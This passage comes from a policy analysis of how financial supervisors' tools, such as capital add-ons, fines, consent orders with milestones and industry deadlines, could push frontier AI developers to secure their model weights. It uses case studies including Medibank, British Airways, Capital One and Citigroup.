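Here ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1. A bank with no losses would get a multiplier of about 0.54, which would cut its requirement nearly in half. The power of 0.8 and the logarithm soften the effect of very large losses.

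If the bank with a BIC of €1.47 billion normally loses €98 million a year, its LC is also €1.47 billion and its multiplier is 1. Suppose a cyberattack then costs it an extra €1 billion in one year. Its ten-year average loss rises to €198 million and its LC to €2.97 billion. The multiplier rises to about 1.25, so the bank needs roughly €360 million more capital. At a 6-point gap, this costs about €22 million a year until the loss drops out of the average ten years later. The extra capital therefore costs the bank about €216 million in total, which adds roughly a fifth to the €1 billion loss.

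The Basel Committee lets each country set the multiplier to 1 for all its banks. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have done so. The requirement then depends only on a bank's income, so two banks with the same income face the same requirement even if one suffers a breach every year. A bank that improves its security gets no reduction. Weak security can raise the requirement only if a supervisor notices it and imposes an add-on.

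There are decent reasons for setting the multiplier to 1. One freak loss can distort a bank's capital requirement for a decade, and the losses may come from a business the bank has since closed. The multiplier can also give managers an incentive to dispute what counts as a loss.

Setting the multiplier to 1 for frontier AI developers would sacrifice very little useful information. They have no confirmed thefts of weights, so a formula based on past thefts would give all of them the best possible score, including any whose weights had been stolen without their knowledge. The loss component also counts only the firm's own losses. If criminals used a stolen model to defraud people, that harm would enter the formula only if a court or regulator made the developer pay for it. An add-on based on inspection avoids both problems, though it depends heavily on the inspector.

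### Three objections

APRA was using a solvency tool to push Medibank toward better security. Capital rules exist to keep firms solvent, and nobody has suggested that the breach left Medibank unable to pay claims. The extra A$250 million is held in investments, so it doesn't fund repairs to Medibank's systems or compensation for its customers. The requirement can still improve security, because the managers who decide how fast to repair the systems also care about the capital. If they don't care enough, the extra capital leaves customers' data no safer.

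A more serious problem is that supervisors tend to impose the charge after a breach. That was too late for Medibank's 9.7 million customers, and the delay would matter even more for weights, which a developer cannot recall once someone has copied them. But supervisors can act before a breach, as APRA did with National Australia Bank and Allianz. After the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, APRA asked 36 large banks, insurers and pension trustees to assess their own governance. It imposed National Australia Bank's add-on because of what that bank's assessment revealed, and APRA (2022) describes the same sequence at Allianz.

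A regulator can act early only if someone tells it about the weakness. Mondaq's *APRA v Bedingo And Adelaide Bank* reports that in June 2020 security testers told Bendigo and Adelaide Bank that a system used by some of its customers had weak passwords and lacked multifactor authentication. Attackers exploited those weaknesses in October 2022, locking thousands of customers out of their accounts. The bank still didn't act on the recommendations, and in March 2023 an attacker got into 257 accounts and made payments worth A$273,140. APRA took the bank to court in August 2026, more than six years after the warning. A capital add-on in 2020 might have prompted the repair for very little money, but only if APRA had seen the testers' report.

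The third objection is that the charge has little effect on a firm with surplus capital, and Medibank's accounts support it. In the year to June 2026, Medibank raised its dividend by 6.7%, paid out 83% of its underlying profit and bought a chain of medical clinics for A$163.5 million. It finished the year with A$182.9 million unallocated. Its health insurance capital was 13.3% of premiums, above its target range of 10% to 12%. Medibank attributes the excess to the A$250 million add-on, without which the ratio would have been about 10.5%. The add-on's yearly cost of A$15 million is a little over 2% of the company's A$638.7 million profit.

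DBS had even less to fear, because its larger requirement might have cost it S$96 million a year, less than 1% of its 2023 profit of about S$10.3 billion. A supervisor could answer this objection by setting a larger add-on, but a very large one could force a financially weaker firm to raise money from investors at a bad moment. Even a modest add-on might stop a firm near its minimum capital requirement from paying a dividend or making an acquisition, so the effect depends on the firm's finances as well as the seriousness of the weakness.

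### Did add-ons speed up the repairs?

The Australian cases show that firms under add-ons usually finish their programmes. Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank and Allianz all completed theirs, as did Westpac, another large bank. Commonwealth Bank took more than four years, and Allianz about three.

It is much harder to say whether the banks would have been slower without the add-on, because APRA rarely used it alone. Commonwealth Bank had also signed a legally enforceable promise to make the repairs. Westpac had signed one too and appointed an independent reviewer to check its progress, according to FX News Group's *APRA removes $500M capital add-on applied to Westpac*. American supervisors put similar promises into consent orders. Public embarrassment probably also motivated the banks. A fair test would compare these firms with similar ones that had the same weaknesses but no add-on,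 and there are few of those.

Medibank's spending doesn't settle it either. Medibank (2025) reports that the company spent A$39.7 million on the consequences of the attack in the year to June 2025, including about A$24 million on better security. The following year the total was A$34.9 million. The company was therefore still paying for security upgrades well after APRA imposed the add-on, but it had begun its repairs before then, and lawsuits gave it another reason to continue. Medibank and APRA agreed the milestones privately, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the programme ran late or APRA was slow to accept it.

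The evidence from DBS is less encouraging. The first multiplier had been in force for more than a year when the bank's services failed again in March 2023, and the higher one did not prevent the failures that autumn. Large computer systems take time to repair, so some of those failures might have happened under any rule. Still, MAS evidently did not think a third increase would be enough. It restricted the bank's activities until the bank had made progress, which probably worried the managers more than another few hundred million dollars of capital would have.

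## When is a fine large enough to change a security budget?

Regulators can fine a company even if it has no solvency supervisor, so fines are the obvious way to attach a financial penalty to weak security at a frontier developer. But a fine changes a security budget only if managers think they might have to pay it. When they set the budget, they don't know whether the weights will be stolen, whether anyone will notice or whether a regulator will manage to collect the fine, so they will discount it for each uncertainty.

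### Size and probability

In the earlier invented example, a theft of weights costs the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. If the developer always had to pay a $45 billion fine after a theft, it would count the whole loss when setting its budget. If it expected to pay only one time in four, the same fine would have the effect of a certain one of $11.25 billion, and a regulator would have to quadruple it to make up the difference. In general:

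fine needed = external loss / chance of having to pay

The same idea appears in the theory of punitive damages, which American courts sometimes award on top of compensation. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The extra payment makes up for the times when injurers do escape.

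A developer pays a fine only if someone notices the theft, the regulator hears of it and proves a violation, and the fine survives any challenge. If half of all thefts are discovered and the regulator successfully fines the developer in half of those cases, the chance that a theft leads to a fine is one in four. For weights, the chance could easily be lower because a theft is so hard to notice.

Even a proven security failure may not lead to a fine. Nation.Cymru's *Two Welsh organisations reprimanded after cyber-attack exposed children’s information* describes a test account that had existed for more than 12 years with the password "Password1". Attackers used it to take the details of 3,300 people, most of them children. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, issued reprimands rather than fines.

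### What a fine does to the example

A fine for theft adds to the developer's own loss, so the earlier spending formula also gives the developer's best budget with a fine. The table uses two fines close to the ceilings in current AI laws, $3 million and 3% of a $30 billion turnover, and the fine that would close the gap, assuming the developer always pays the fine after a theft.

| Fine for a theft | Best extra spending | Remaining chance of theft |
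|---|---|---|
| None | $108.1 million | 3.16% |
| $3 million | $108.2 million | 3.16% |
| $900 million | $121.8 million | 2.91% |
| $45 billion | $450 million | 1% |

The $3 million fine raises the best budget by about $50,000, which wouldn't pay for one more security engineer. The $900 million fine raises it by about $14 million. If the developer expects to pay the fine only one time in four, that increase falls to $3.5 million, and closing the gap would take a fine of $180 billion.

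A fine of $45 billion is one and a half times the developer's yearly turnover. A company can't lose more than it owns, so beyond some point a larger fine doesn't add to deterrence. Lawyers describe a company that can't pay what it owes as "judgment-proof".

The model may understate the effect of smaller fines. A fine might reduce a company's market value by more than the amount of the fine, as the add-on did at Medibank, and executives might worry about their own bonuses. But these effects would have to be very large for a $3 million fine to matter to a company with $30 billion in sales.

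### Fining the missing safeguard

A regulator can also require specific safeguards and fine any developer that lacks them, even if no weights have been stolen. These fines don't depend on detecting a theft, because an inspector can check whether the weights are on an isolated server even if nobody can tell whether a spy has copied them.

A fine for missing protections can also be much smaller than a fine for theft, because the developer would pay it whenever inspectors found the gap, not only in the unlikely event of a theft. Suppose the rule requires the protections that $450 million buys in the example. Complying leaves the developer $234 million worse off than its own preferred budget would, so a fine slightly above $234 million is enough if inspectors always find the gap.

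Many data protection cases fall between these two designs. The law punishes missing safeguards, but the regulator usually looks for them only after a breach. In the example, a fine imposed this way would have to be about $10.1 billion to make complying as cheap as ignoring the rule. A developer that ignored the rule would minimize its expected costs by spending $225 million on security and accepting a 1.8% chance of theft.

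| What triggers the fine | Fine needed if the developer always pays | If it pays one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| Any theft | $45 billion | $180 billion |
| A theft from a developer without the required safeguards | $10.1 billion | $40.5 billion |
| Missing safeguards, with or without a theft | $234 million | $935 million |

The low figure in the last row depends on the regulator choosing the right safeguards. If its list is out of date, developers may buy the listed safeguards and neglect others that would stop a thief. The incentive is also all-or-nothing. If the fine were $200 million, the developer would pay it and go on spending $108 million, so the rule would raise revenue without making the weights safer.

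### British Airways and Marriott

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for failing to protect personal data. Two of the first major cases were in Britain, which still applied EU law at the time.

In June 2018, an attacker used a supplier employee's login to get into British Airways' network, then altered the airline's website to collect customers' card details. The airline found out more than two months later, when a third party told it, according to IBB Law's *£20m fine for British Airways data breach*. The ICO (2020) wrote in its penalty notice that it was punishing the airline's own security failures, "not the actions of third parties". Those failures had existed for some time, but the ICO acted on them only after the attack.

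In July 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183.39 million, about 1.5% of the airline's turnover. The final penalty, in October 2020, was £20 million, which the law firm White & Case calculated was 11% of the proposed fine.

The ICO had calculated the first figure with the help of an unpublished internal guide that tied fines to turnover. British Airways argued that using the guide was unlawful, and the ICO agreed to set it aside. Without it, the ICO arrived at £30 million. It took off 20% because the airline had reported the attack promptly, cooperated and limited the damage, and because press coverage had already hurt the airline and warned other firms. It took off another £4 million because of the pandemic, although it didn't think the fine would cause financial hardship.

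Marriott's penalty also fell. The ICO proposed £99.2 million, then decided on £28 million before discounts lowered it to £22.4 million and finally £18.4 million, according to Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million*. Faegre Drinker's *Marriott Cyberattack Fine Reduced as ICO Shifts Penalty Policy* (2020) attributes the steep drop in both cases to the ICO's move away from the turnover guide.

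The intruder was inside the systems of Starwood, a hotel group owned by Marriott, from 2014 until September 2018 (Stephenson Harwood, 2020). The fine covered only the last four months, because the GDPR did not apply before then, and came to about 61p for each of the 30.1 million European records involved. The discount also rewarded Marriott for security investments it had planned before it knew of the breach, according to SCL's *Marriott fined £18.4m by ICO for breach involving 339m customer records*. Rewarding such plans is sensible because it gives firms a reason to invest before anything goes wrong.

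After the British Airways decision, a lawyer told Out-Law, a legal news service, that challenging the ICO seemed "certainly commercially worthwhile". Other companies could conclude the same and expect to pay much less than any proposed fine. The £20 million penalty is the largest of the 28 British fines in Enforcement Tracker's database (*British Airways*), but it was only about 0.16% of the airline's turnover. At that rate, the developer in the example would be fined $49 million. Even if that fine were certain to follow a theft, it would add less than $800,000 to the developer's best security budget.

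The ICO did not try to apply the deterrence formula. It wrote that it was not its role to establish how much damage any particular customer had suffered, and it added nothing to the fine to deter other companies. It insisted that turnover was still relevant, because a fine that hurts a small business might be insignificant to an airline. Its caution is understandable, since it would have struggled to defend an estimate of the total harm, let alone of the chance that a similar breach would stay hidden. A regulator fining an AI developer for stolen weights would have even less evidence for either estimate.

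### Orders to spend money on security

A bigger security budget might not have prevented the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit reporting company, which exposed the personal details of about 147 million people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, alleged that Equifax had failed to fix a software flaw after a warning in March of that year. Equifax's security team had ordered the flaw fixed within 48 hours, but nobody checked that it was. The intruders also found administrators' passwords stored in plain text.

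Equifax's 2019 data-breach settlement with the FTC and other regulators was worth between $575 million and $700 million (FTC, 2019). Between $300 million and $425 million was for affected consumers, and $275 million went to the states and a federal consumer agency. The settlement came to less than $5 per affected person, although it was the largest data-security settlement the FTC had reached, according to Claims Journal's *Equifax Agrees to Pay $700 Million to Settle U.S. Breach Probe* (2019).

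In a related class action, Equifax also agreed to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years, according to Security Magazine. A requirement like this sets the security budget directly, so nobody has to work out how large a fine would persuade managers to spend as much. But a company can count money it would have spent anyway, or spend the required amount badly. The FTC tried to prevent bad spending by requiring an outside assessment every two years, in which the assessor must test samples, interview staff and cite evidence. The board must also certify compliance each year.

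T-Mobile, the American mobile operator, suffered breaches in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The 2021 breach affected 76.6 million people and one in 2023 affected 37 million, according to Claims Journal's *US Reaches $31.5 Million Settlement With T-Mobile Over Data Breaches* (2024). In September 2024, T-Mobile agreed to pay the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a $15.75 million penalty and to spend the same amount on security over two years, but it did not accept that it had broken any rule.

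The penalty in the FCC's *In the Matter of T-Mobile US, Inc* (2024) was about 21 cents for each person affected by the 2021 breach alone. The required repairs included dividing up the network so that an intruder could not move freely through it, and introducing logins that resist phishing. The agency estimated that this work would probably cost about ten times the penalty, or more than $150 million. The order to repair its systems would therefore affect T-Mobile's finances far more than the fine.

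T-Mobile's repeated breaches all came before this penalty, so they aren't evidence that fines fail, though they do show how slow the process can be. The settlement also defines "reasonable" security partly by industry norms. That would be a poor benchmark for AI developers if most of them stop around SL3, because a developer could meet it without reaching SL4.

### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent penalties have varied widely, and many have been small. In May 2026 the Italian privacy regulator fined the phone company Wind Tre €1.7 million for security failures affecting more than 365,000 customers (European Data Protection Board, *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures*). In October 2026 its Swedish counterpart fined the company Miljödata 1.8 million kronor after intruders reached records on 2.2 million people and moved around undetected for three days (Rijo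 2026, *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings*). Miljödata's fine, which it could still appeal, was less than one krona per person. Wind Tre's was more than 50 times as large per person.

A regulator may reduce a fine when the company is in financial trouble. In 2025, the ICO reduced its fine on 23andMe, a genetic testing company, for a 2023 breach from £4.49 million to £2.31 million because the company's finances had collapsed and it had filed for bankruptcy in the United States. The Spanish regulator instead started from the company's turnover before the bankruptcy and fined it €2.4 million, according to Mondaq's *The 23andMe Cyber Saga Continues At A Global Scale*. A developer that lost its lead, and much of its value, after a theft of its weights might ask for the same leniency. Managers who expect to get it will discount the fine further.

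### The reward for not looking

A developer can reduce the fines it expects to pay by making a theft less likely or by making a theft less likely to be discovered. Suppose the fine for a theft is $900 million, the remaining chance of a theft is about 3%, and better record-keeping would raise the chance that a theft is discovered from 25% to 75%. Better record-keeping would then add about $14 million to the developer's expected fines, on top of its own cost. If the fine were $45 billion and the chance of a theft 1%, it would add $225 million.

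The deterrence formula calls for larger fines when thefts are hard to detect, but larger fines also give developers a stronger reason to keep thefts hard to detect.

Developers have good reasons of their own to pay for some monitoring. In the example, an alarm that stops a theft in progress could save the developer $5 billion. Records that only prove a theft months later help the developer much less, though they could help a government prepare for what the thief does next. Breach fines discourage this kind of record-keeping most.

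A firm can avoid discovering a breach without anyone lying. A manager can delete access logs after 30 days, or decide not to pay for an investigation that might find something. It is hard to say how common this is, because a firm that succeeds leaves no case to study, and poor monitoring often has more ordinary causes. The ICO reprimanded ACRO, Britain's criminal records office, after failures in patching and security monitoring led to a breach (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Criminal Records Office After 2023 Breach*).

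### Making disclosure the cheaper choice

The GDPR generally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach. The ICO and the Spanish regulator both found that 23andMe had missed this deadline. The ICO accepted the company's reasons, but the Spanish regulator imposed €400,000 of its €2.4 million fine specifically for the delay.

A reporting duty doesn't help if the company never finds the breach, so regulators need to require monitoring as well. The FCC's rules require phone companies to take reasonable measures to "discover and protect against" attempts to access certain customer data without permission. A similar rule for model weights could require a developer to keep access records for several years and fine it if the records were missing. If inspectors checked, the developer would have nothing to gain from not looking for breaches.

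Regulators can also reduce a fine when a company reports its own breach, but whether the discount makes reporting worthwhile depends on how likely a hidden breach is to be discovered. British Airways' prompt report was one of several reasons for its 20% reduction. Suppose a company could get that whole reduction just by reporting. For every $100 of the normal fine, it would pay $80 if it reported the breach and $100 if it hid the breach and was caught. A company that cares only about money would hide the breach unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 80%. If the fine for a hidden breach were five times the normal fine, reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was above 16%.

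A very generous discount would have a similar effect, but it would also weaken the incentive to prevent the theft. Heavy penalties for hiding a breach don't weaken that incentive, but they could make managers even more reluctant to look for one, so these penalties work best alongside required monitoring.

Employees can tell a regulator about security failures that their company would rather not disclose. The FTC invited Equifax's staff to file complaints if they believed the company was breaking its security promises, and to include the word "whistleblower". If ten people know about a hidden theft and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Legal protection from retaliation should raise that chance, since employees who report a theft may risk their careers and, at an AI company, valuable shares.

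Staff can also report a missing safeguard before anyone has exploited it. Customers occasionally can too. A client of the South African bank FNB found that its app was exposing other people's details and told the regulator, which later fined the bank 1 million rand, according to ITWeb's *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation*. Customers of an AI developer can't see how it stores its weights, so its regulator would depend much more on employees and contractors.

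## How do supervisors get security work finished on time?

A regulator that finds that a safeguard is missing still has to get the company to install it, which can take years. Cutting a developer's weights off from outside networks, for instance, might mean replacing its storage, rewriting the software its researchers use and renegotiating with cloud suppliers. Bank supervisors handle long projects like this by agreeing on milestones with the bank, checking each one and increasing the pressure if the bank falls behind.

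### From examination to release

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, used this method after a 2019 breach at Capital One, a large credit card lender. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) for the bank shows how the stages work together.

Supervisors first examine a bank. They can read its internal reports and question its staff without waiting for a breach, and they then write down what they found. The OCC found that Capital One had moved its computing to the cloud around 2015 without properly assessing the risks, and that it handled security alerts badly. It also found that the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and that its board had failed to act effectively on some that the auditors did report. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings.

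Next, the bank writes a plan for the supervisor to approve. Capital One had 60 days to list every repair, with a timeline and the people responsible for each one. It had 90 days to submit six more detailed plans, on subjects such as cloud security and internal audit. It needed permission to depart significantly from these plans, and had to request more time in writing, explaining the special circumstances. Naming the people responsible makes it harder for executives to blame each other when the bank misses a deadline.

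The bank then reports its progress. Capital One's board had to set up a committee made up mostly of people from outside management, and send the OCC a report every quarter. Someone who didn't do the repairs also has to check that they work, which bankers call independent validation. At a large bank, internal auditors usually check first, then the supervisor's examiners.

The order lasts until the supervisor ends it in writing. If the bank falls behind, the supervisor can fine it again, restrict its business or demand new executives. If the bank completes the work, the supervisor ends the order, but an order can also end with work unfinished. The OCC ends one when the remaining parts have become outdated or irrelevant, or when it moves them into a new order (OCC, 2025).

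### Why dates suit security work

Because thefts can go unnoticed, a year without a known breach is weak evidence that a company is secure. An inspector can much more easily check whether the company removed its weights from employees' laptops by March, or whether hired testers failed to break in in June. Interim checks also reveal problems earlier. If a five-year programme has only a final deadline, the supervisor may not discover until the fifth year that the work is two years behind.

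Penalties for delay can also be fairly small and still work. In the earlier invented example, a rule requiring $450 million of security spending left the developer $234 million worse off than it would have been with its own preferred budget. If the developer pays 8% a year to raise money, putting off that loss for a year is worth about $19 million. A penalty slightly above that for each year of delay would make it cheaper to do the work now.

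Modest penalties only work if the developer expects them to continue until it complies. If it expects the supervisor to give up after five years, the penalties would cost it about $75 million in today's money, and it would rather pay them than lose $234 million.

### Capital One

The Capital One breach exposed the data of 106 million people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In August 2020 the OCC fined the bank $80 million because it had failed to assess the risks before moving to the cloud and had failed to fix the problems in time (OCC 2020). The fine came to about 75 cents per person, but it was very large by the agency's own standards. The OCC had fined only one company before under its information security guidelines, for $180,000 in 2005, according to LexBlog.

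The consent order probably had more effect on the bank's daily business. Once Capital One had submitted its plan for assessing risks, it had to send the examiner a full risk assessment before making any major technology change. That requirement would matter to any bank rebuilding its computer systems, but it didn't stop Capital One's move to the cloud, and the bank closed its last data centre in 2020 as planned.

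The OCC ended its order in August 2022, about two years after issuing it. American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach* reports that the agency said the bank's "safety and soundness" no longer required the extra oversight. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, ended a parallel order in July 2023, but Federal Reserve (2023) gives no reason. The bank seems to have satisfied both supervisors fairly quickly, but outsiders can't judge from either statement how much safer it had become.

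### Citigroup

Citigroup has taken much longer. The orders against it cover risk management, internal controls and data quality. Security is at most a part of them, but rebuilding old computer systems is similar to security work. Simpson Thacher's *Key Takeaways From Bank Regulatory Enforcement Actions Against Citi* (2020) says the Federal Reserve had already issued orders identifying the weaknesses in 2013 and 2015.

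In 2020 Citibank accidentally sent about $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon. That October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined the bank $400 million, and both the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered fixes to risk management and internal controls. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) imposing the fine warned that slow progress could lead to limits on dividends and the replacement of executives or directors.

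Citigroup made slow progress, and in July 2024 the OCC fined its main bank another $75 million. According to OCC (2024), the bank had violated the 2020 order and lacked processes to monitor how poor data affected its reports to regulators. The Federal Reserve fined the parent company $60.6 million on the same day, bringing the day's total to $135.6 million, according to Federal Reserve (2024).

The OCC also carried out part of its earlier threat, citing the bank's "failure to meet remediation milestones". The OCC's *Amendment to the October 7, 2020 Consent Order* gave the bank 30 days to submit a process for checking, before any dividend, that it was spending enough on the repairs. Until the examiner accepted that process, the bank needed permission for each dividend, though it could still pay its parent enough to cover debts and other fixed obligations. The amendment notes that the bank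 met all its capital requirements, so the OCC was restricting dividends to speed up the repairs.

Fines alone would have given Citigroup little reason to hurry. The bank spent $3.3 billion on its "transformation" in 2025, according to *Citi souhaite résoudre rapidement ses contraintes réglementaires aux États-Unis* (Bautzer and Anand, Reuters, October 2026). At 8% a year, postponing that much work by a year would save $264 million, almost twice the 2024 fines. But the bank had other reasons to finish. Supervisors examine expansion plans more closely while the orders are in force, and one analyst told Reuters that release from the orders could bring in more investors.

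The OCC removed the 2024 amendment in December 2025, but the 2020 orders remained in force. Citi (2025) said at the time that most of its programmes were "at or nearly at target-state". By October 2026 its chief executive, Jane Fraser, estimated that the work was about 90% complete. The bank now hopes to send its internal audit to the supervisors by the first quarter of 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026). Both supervisors must agree before the orders are lifted.

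### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's case concerned governance, not security. To meet sales targets, its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The case shows how much a limit on growth can cost a bank compared with a fine.

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The order carried no fine. It called for an independent review of the first reforms by the end of September 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025. The bank gave each full-time employee $2,000 to mark the end of the cap.

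Nobody knows how fast Wells Fargo would have grown without the cap, so any estimate of what the cap cost it is rough. Bank of America's assets grew by about 43% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. Suppose Wells Fargo would have grown steadily at half that rate, and that each extra $100 of assets would have earned 50 cents of profit a year. The cap would then have cost it about $150 million of profit in the first year and nearly $2 billion in the seventh, or roughly $7 billion over the seven years. By comparison, its main fines and settlements with the authorities over the fake accounts came to about $3.2 billion ($185 million in 2016 and $3 billion in 2020). Shareholders didn't lose the whole $7 billion, because a smaller bank needs less capital and can return the rest to them.

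Unlike a one-off fine, a cap on a bank's size costs the bank more each year it lasts. The longer the bank delays, the more reason it has to finish the work, but the first year of delay costs it little. A cap would hurt a company that doubles in size every year much sooner than it hurt Wells Fargo.

A cap can also hurt other people. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve had to relax Wells Fargo's cap so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

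| Bank | Weakness | Supervisors' fines in these actions | Other pressure | Time under the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Cloud security | $80 million | Risk assessment before each major technology change | Two years with the OCC, nearly three with the Federal Reserve |
| Citigroup | Risk management and data | $400 million, then $135.6 million | Limits on dividends until the OCC accepted a spending review | Six years by October 2026, and not finished |
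| Wells Fargo | Governance | None | No growth in total assets | Seven years and four months until the cap ended |

Wells Fargo and Citigroup are much larger than Capital One was, and their problems were broader, so the table does not show that harsher pressure makes repairs slower.

### Deadlines for a whole industry

A supervisor can also set deadlines for every firm at once. New York's financial regulator did this with its cybersecurity rule, which took effect in March 2017. Firms had about six months to appoint a head of security and write a security programme, a year to start testing their defences, 18 months to encrypt sensitive data and two years to address security risks from their suppliers. The regulator tightened the rule in November 2023 and again phased in the changes over two years, ending with a requirement for multifactor authentication for almost everyone who uses a firm's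 systems.

Each year the firm's top executive and security chief must sign a statement that the firm materially complied. If it didn't, they must say so and give a timetable for fixing the problems. This lets firms report unfinished work honestly instead of claiming that everything is done, although the regulator still relies heavily on self-reporting.

The federal programme for chemical plants relied more on inspection. According to Mitch and colleagues, it aimed to reduce the risk of sabotage, theft or misuse at high-risk sites. Each site had to write a security plan that met 18 general standards, but it could choose how to meet them. The plan could include measures that the site hadn't yet built. Government inspectors visited before approving the plan and came back later to check it. The government could fine a site for each day of a violation or order it to close.

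Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023. The roughly 3,200 sites it covered kept their fences and cameras, but inspectors could no longer enforce the sites' security plans. The agency in charge said more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap. A company can reasonably postpone an expensive repair if inspectors may soon lose the power to check on it.

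North American electricity companies face the closest thing to a standing system of milestones. Under the NERC CIP standards, which cover the cyber and physical security of the main power grid, a company that breaks a rule must explain the cause and submit a mitigation plan. If the work will take more than three months, the plan must include milestones no more than three months apart, and a regional enforcement body checks that the company has completed them.

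The maximum penalty in the United States is more than $1 million a day for each violation. At $1.5 million a day, the developer in the invented example would owe $234 million after 156 days, enough to cancel out what it saves by ignoring the rule. Actual penalties are much lower. In 2019 NERC, the body that oversees the standards, announced a $10 million penalty against a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy. The penalty covered 127 violations, an average of about $79,000 each, which is less than a tenth of the maximum for a single day.

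### What can go wrong

The most obvious weakness of deadlines is that they slip. Citigroup is still fixing problems that the Federal Reserve first raised in 2013. Some delay is understandable because nobody can predict exactly how long it takes to rebuild a bank's data systems, and a supervisor that refuses every extension may get rushed work. But if extensions are easy to get, managers will stop taking deadlines seriously.

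Politics can also affect when a company finishes required work. Tim Long, a former senior OCC official, told Reuters it made sense for Citigroup to try to finish under the Trump administration, before new regulators take a different approach. A company that expects a more lenient regulator after the next election has a reason to wait instead.

A company can also finish the paperwork without finishing the work. Many of Capital One's earliest deadlines were for documents, including the seven plans due within 90 days. Plans help the supervisor see early on what the company intends to do, but they don't keep attackers out. Independent validation is supposed to catch unfinished work. In the summer of 2026, Citigroup's internal auditors rejected a submission on whether the bank could trace its totals back to the original records, according to Bautzer and Anand's source. That is how validation should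 work, but internal auditors are employees of the company, and Capital One's had missed the weaknesses in its cloud systems.

Validation also takes staff, and supervisors may not have enough. The chemical programme began in 2007, but the government approved no site's security plan until 2012. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2013 that clearing the backlog of about 3,100 plans could take seven to nine years. The programme later worked through the backlog faster than that, but the government had no deadline, and for years it kept many companies that did have deadlines waiting. Mitch and colleagues found that security regimes had more frequent gaps when a basic element, such as expert staff or a way of checking compliance, was weak. There are only a few frontier developers, so the queue would be shorter, but the supervisor would have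 to compete with them for people who understand their systems.

Finally, a company can complete the whole list and still be exposed. The American retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within about three months, intruders had used a refrigeration contractor's login to get in and steal some 40 million card numbers.

The risk grows with the length of the programme, because attackers keep improving while the company works through a list written years earlier. A supervisor can reduce the risk by updating the list and making the last milestone a test. For a developer's weights, that could mean hiring skilled attackers to try to copy them and keeping the order in force until they fail. This would be slower and more expensive than checking that the company had installed everything. The testers would also probably be weaker than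 the best state hackers, so passing the test would leave some doubt about whether the developer had reached SL5.

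## Did regulated firms spend more on security, and were they breached less?

Target lost 40 million card numbers after passing its assessment under the card industry's standard, but one case can't show whether the standard made breaches rarer. Researchers measure the effect of a security rule by comparing many firms with and without it, or the same firms before and after it takes effect. Their results suggest that security rules probably raise spending. The evidence that they reduce breaches is weaker, and nearly all of it concerns personal records rather than trade secrets or model weights.

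### Spending under the EU's network security rules

The European Union has had security rules for sectors such as energy, banking and health care since 2018. A broader law called NIS2, which member states had to adopt by October 2024, added sectors such as food, waste water and public administration. For the most important organisations, it allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

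ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveys organisations every year about how such rules affect their budgets. Its *NIS Investments 2025* (2025) draws on responses from 1,080 professionals, and 83% of the organisations in the sample were large. The median security budget was €1.5 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *ENISA 2025 NIS Investments Report*, slightly more than in the previous edition. ComplexDiscovery's *The ENISA NIS Investments 2024 Report* shows that the earlier rise was larger, from €0.7 million in 2022 to €1.4 million in 2023, when organisations were preparing for NIS2.

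The doubling of the median security budget probably overstates how much spending rose. Security took 7.1% of IT budgets in 2022 and 9% in 2023, so its share rose by about a quarter. For the median security budget to double, the typical IT budget must also have grown by about half, from roughly €10 million to €15 million. Few organisations expand that fast in a year, so ENISA may have surveyed larger ones the second time.

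The surveys also lack a proper unregulated group for comparison. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* (2024) comes closest, and found that the sectors NIS2 added spent about as much as those already under the older rules. Perhaps the older rules had done little to raise budgets, or perhaps the newly added sectors had already raised theirs in anticipation. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

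A bigger budget doesn't guarantee that the work gets done, either. MLex's *EU companies focusing cybersecurity spending on tech, agency says* (2025) reports that in 2025 organisations were moving money from staff to technology and outside services, while delays in fixing known software flaws persisted. Smaller firms may not get the money at all, since 34% of small and medium-sized firms in the 2024 survey said they would be unable to ask for the extra budget that NIS2 required.

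### Notification laws and identity theft

The best-known study of outcomes, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), examines American laws that make firms tell people when their data leaks. California's law took effect in 2003, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the study could compare changes in identity theft complaints to the FTC in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't. It covered all 50 states in 16 half-year periods from 2002 to 2009 and adjusted for factors such as unemployment, income and other kinds of fraud.

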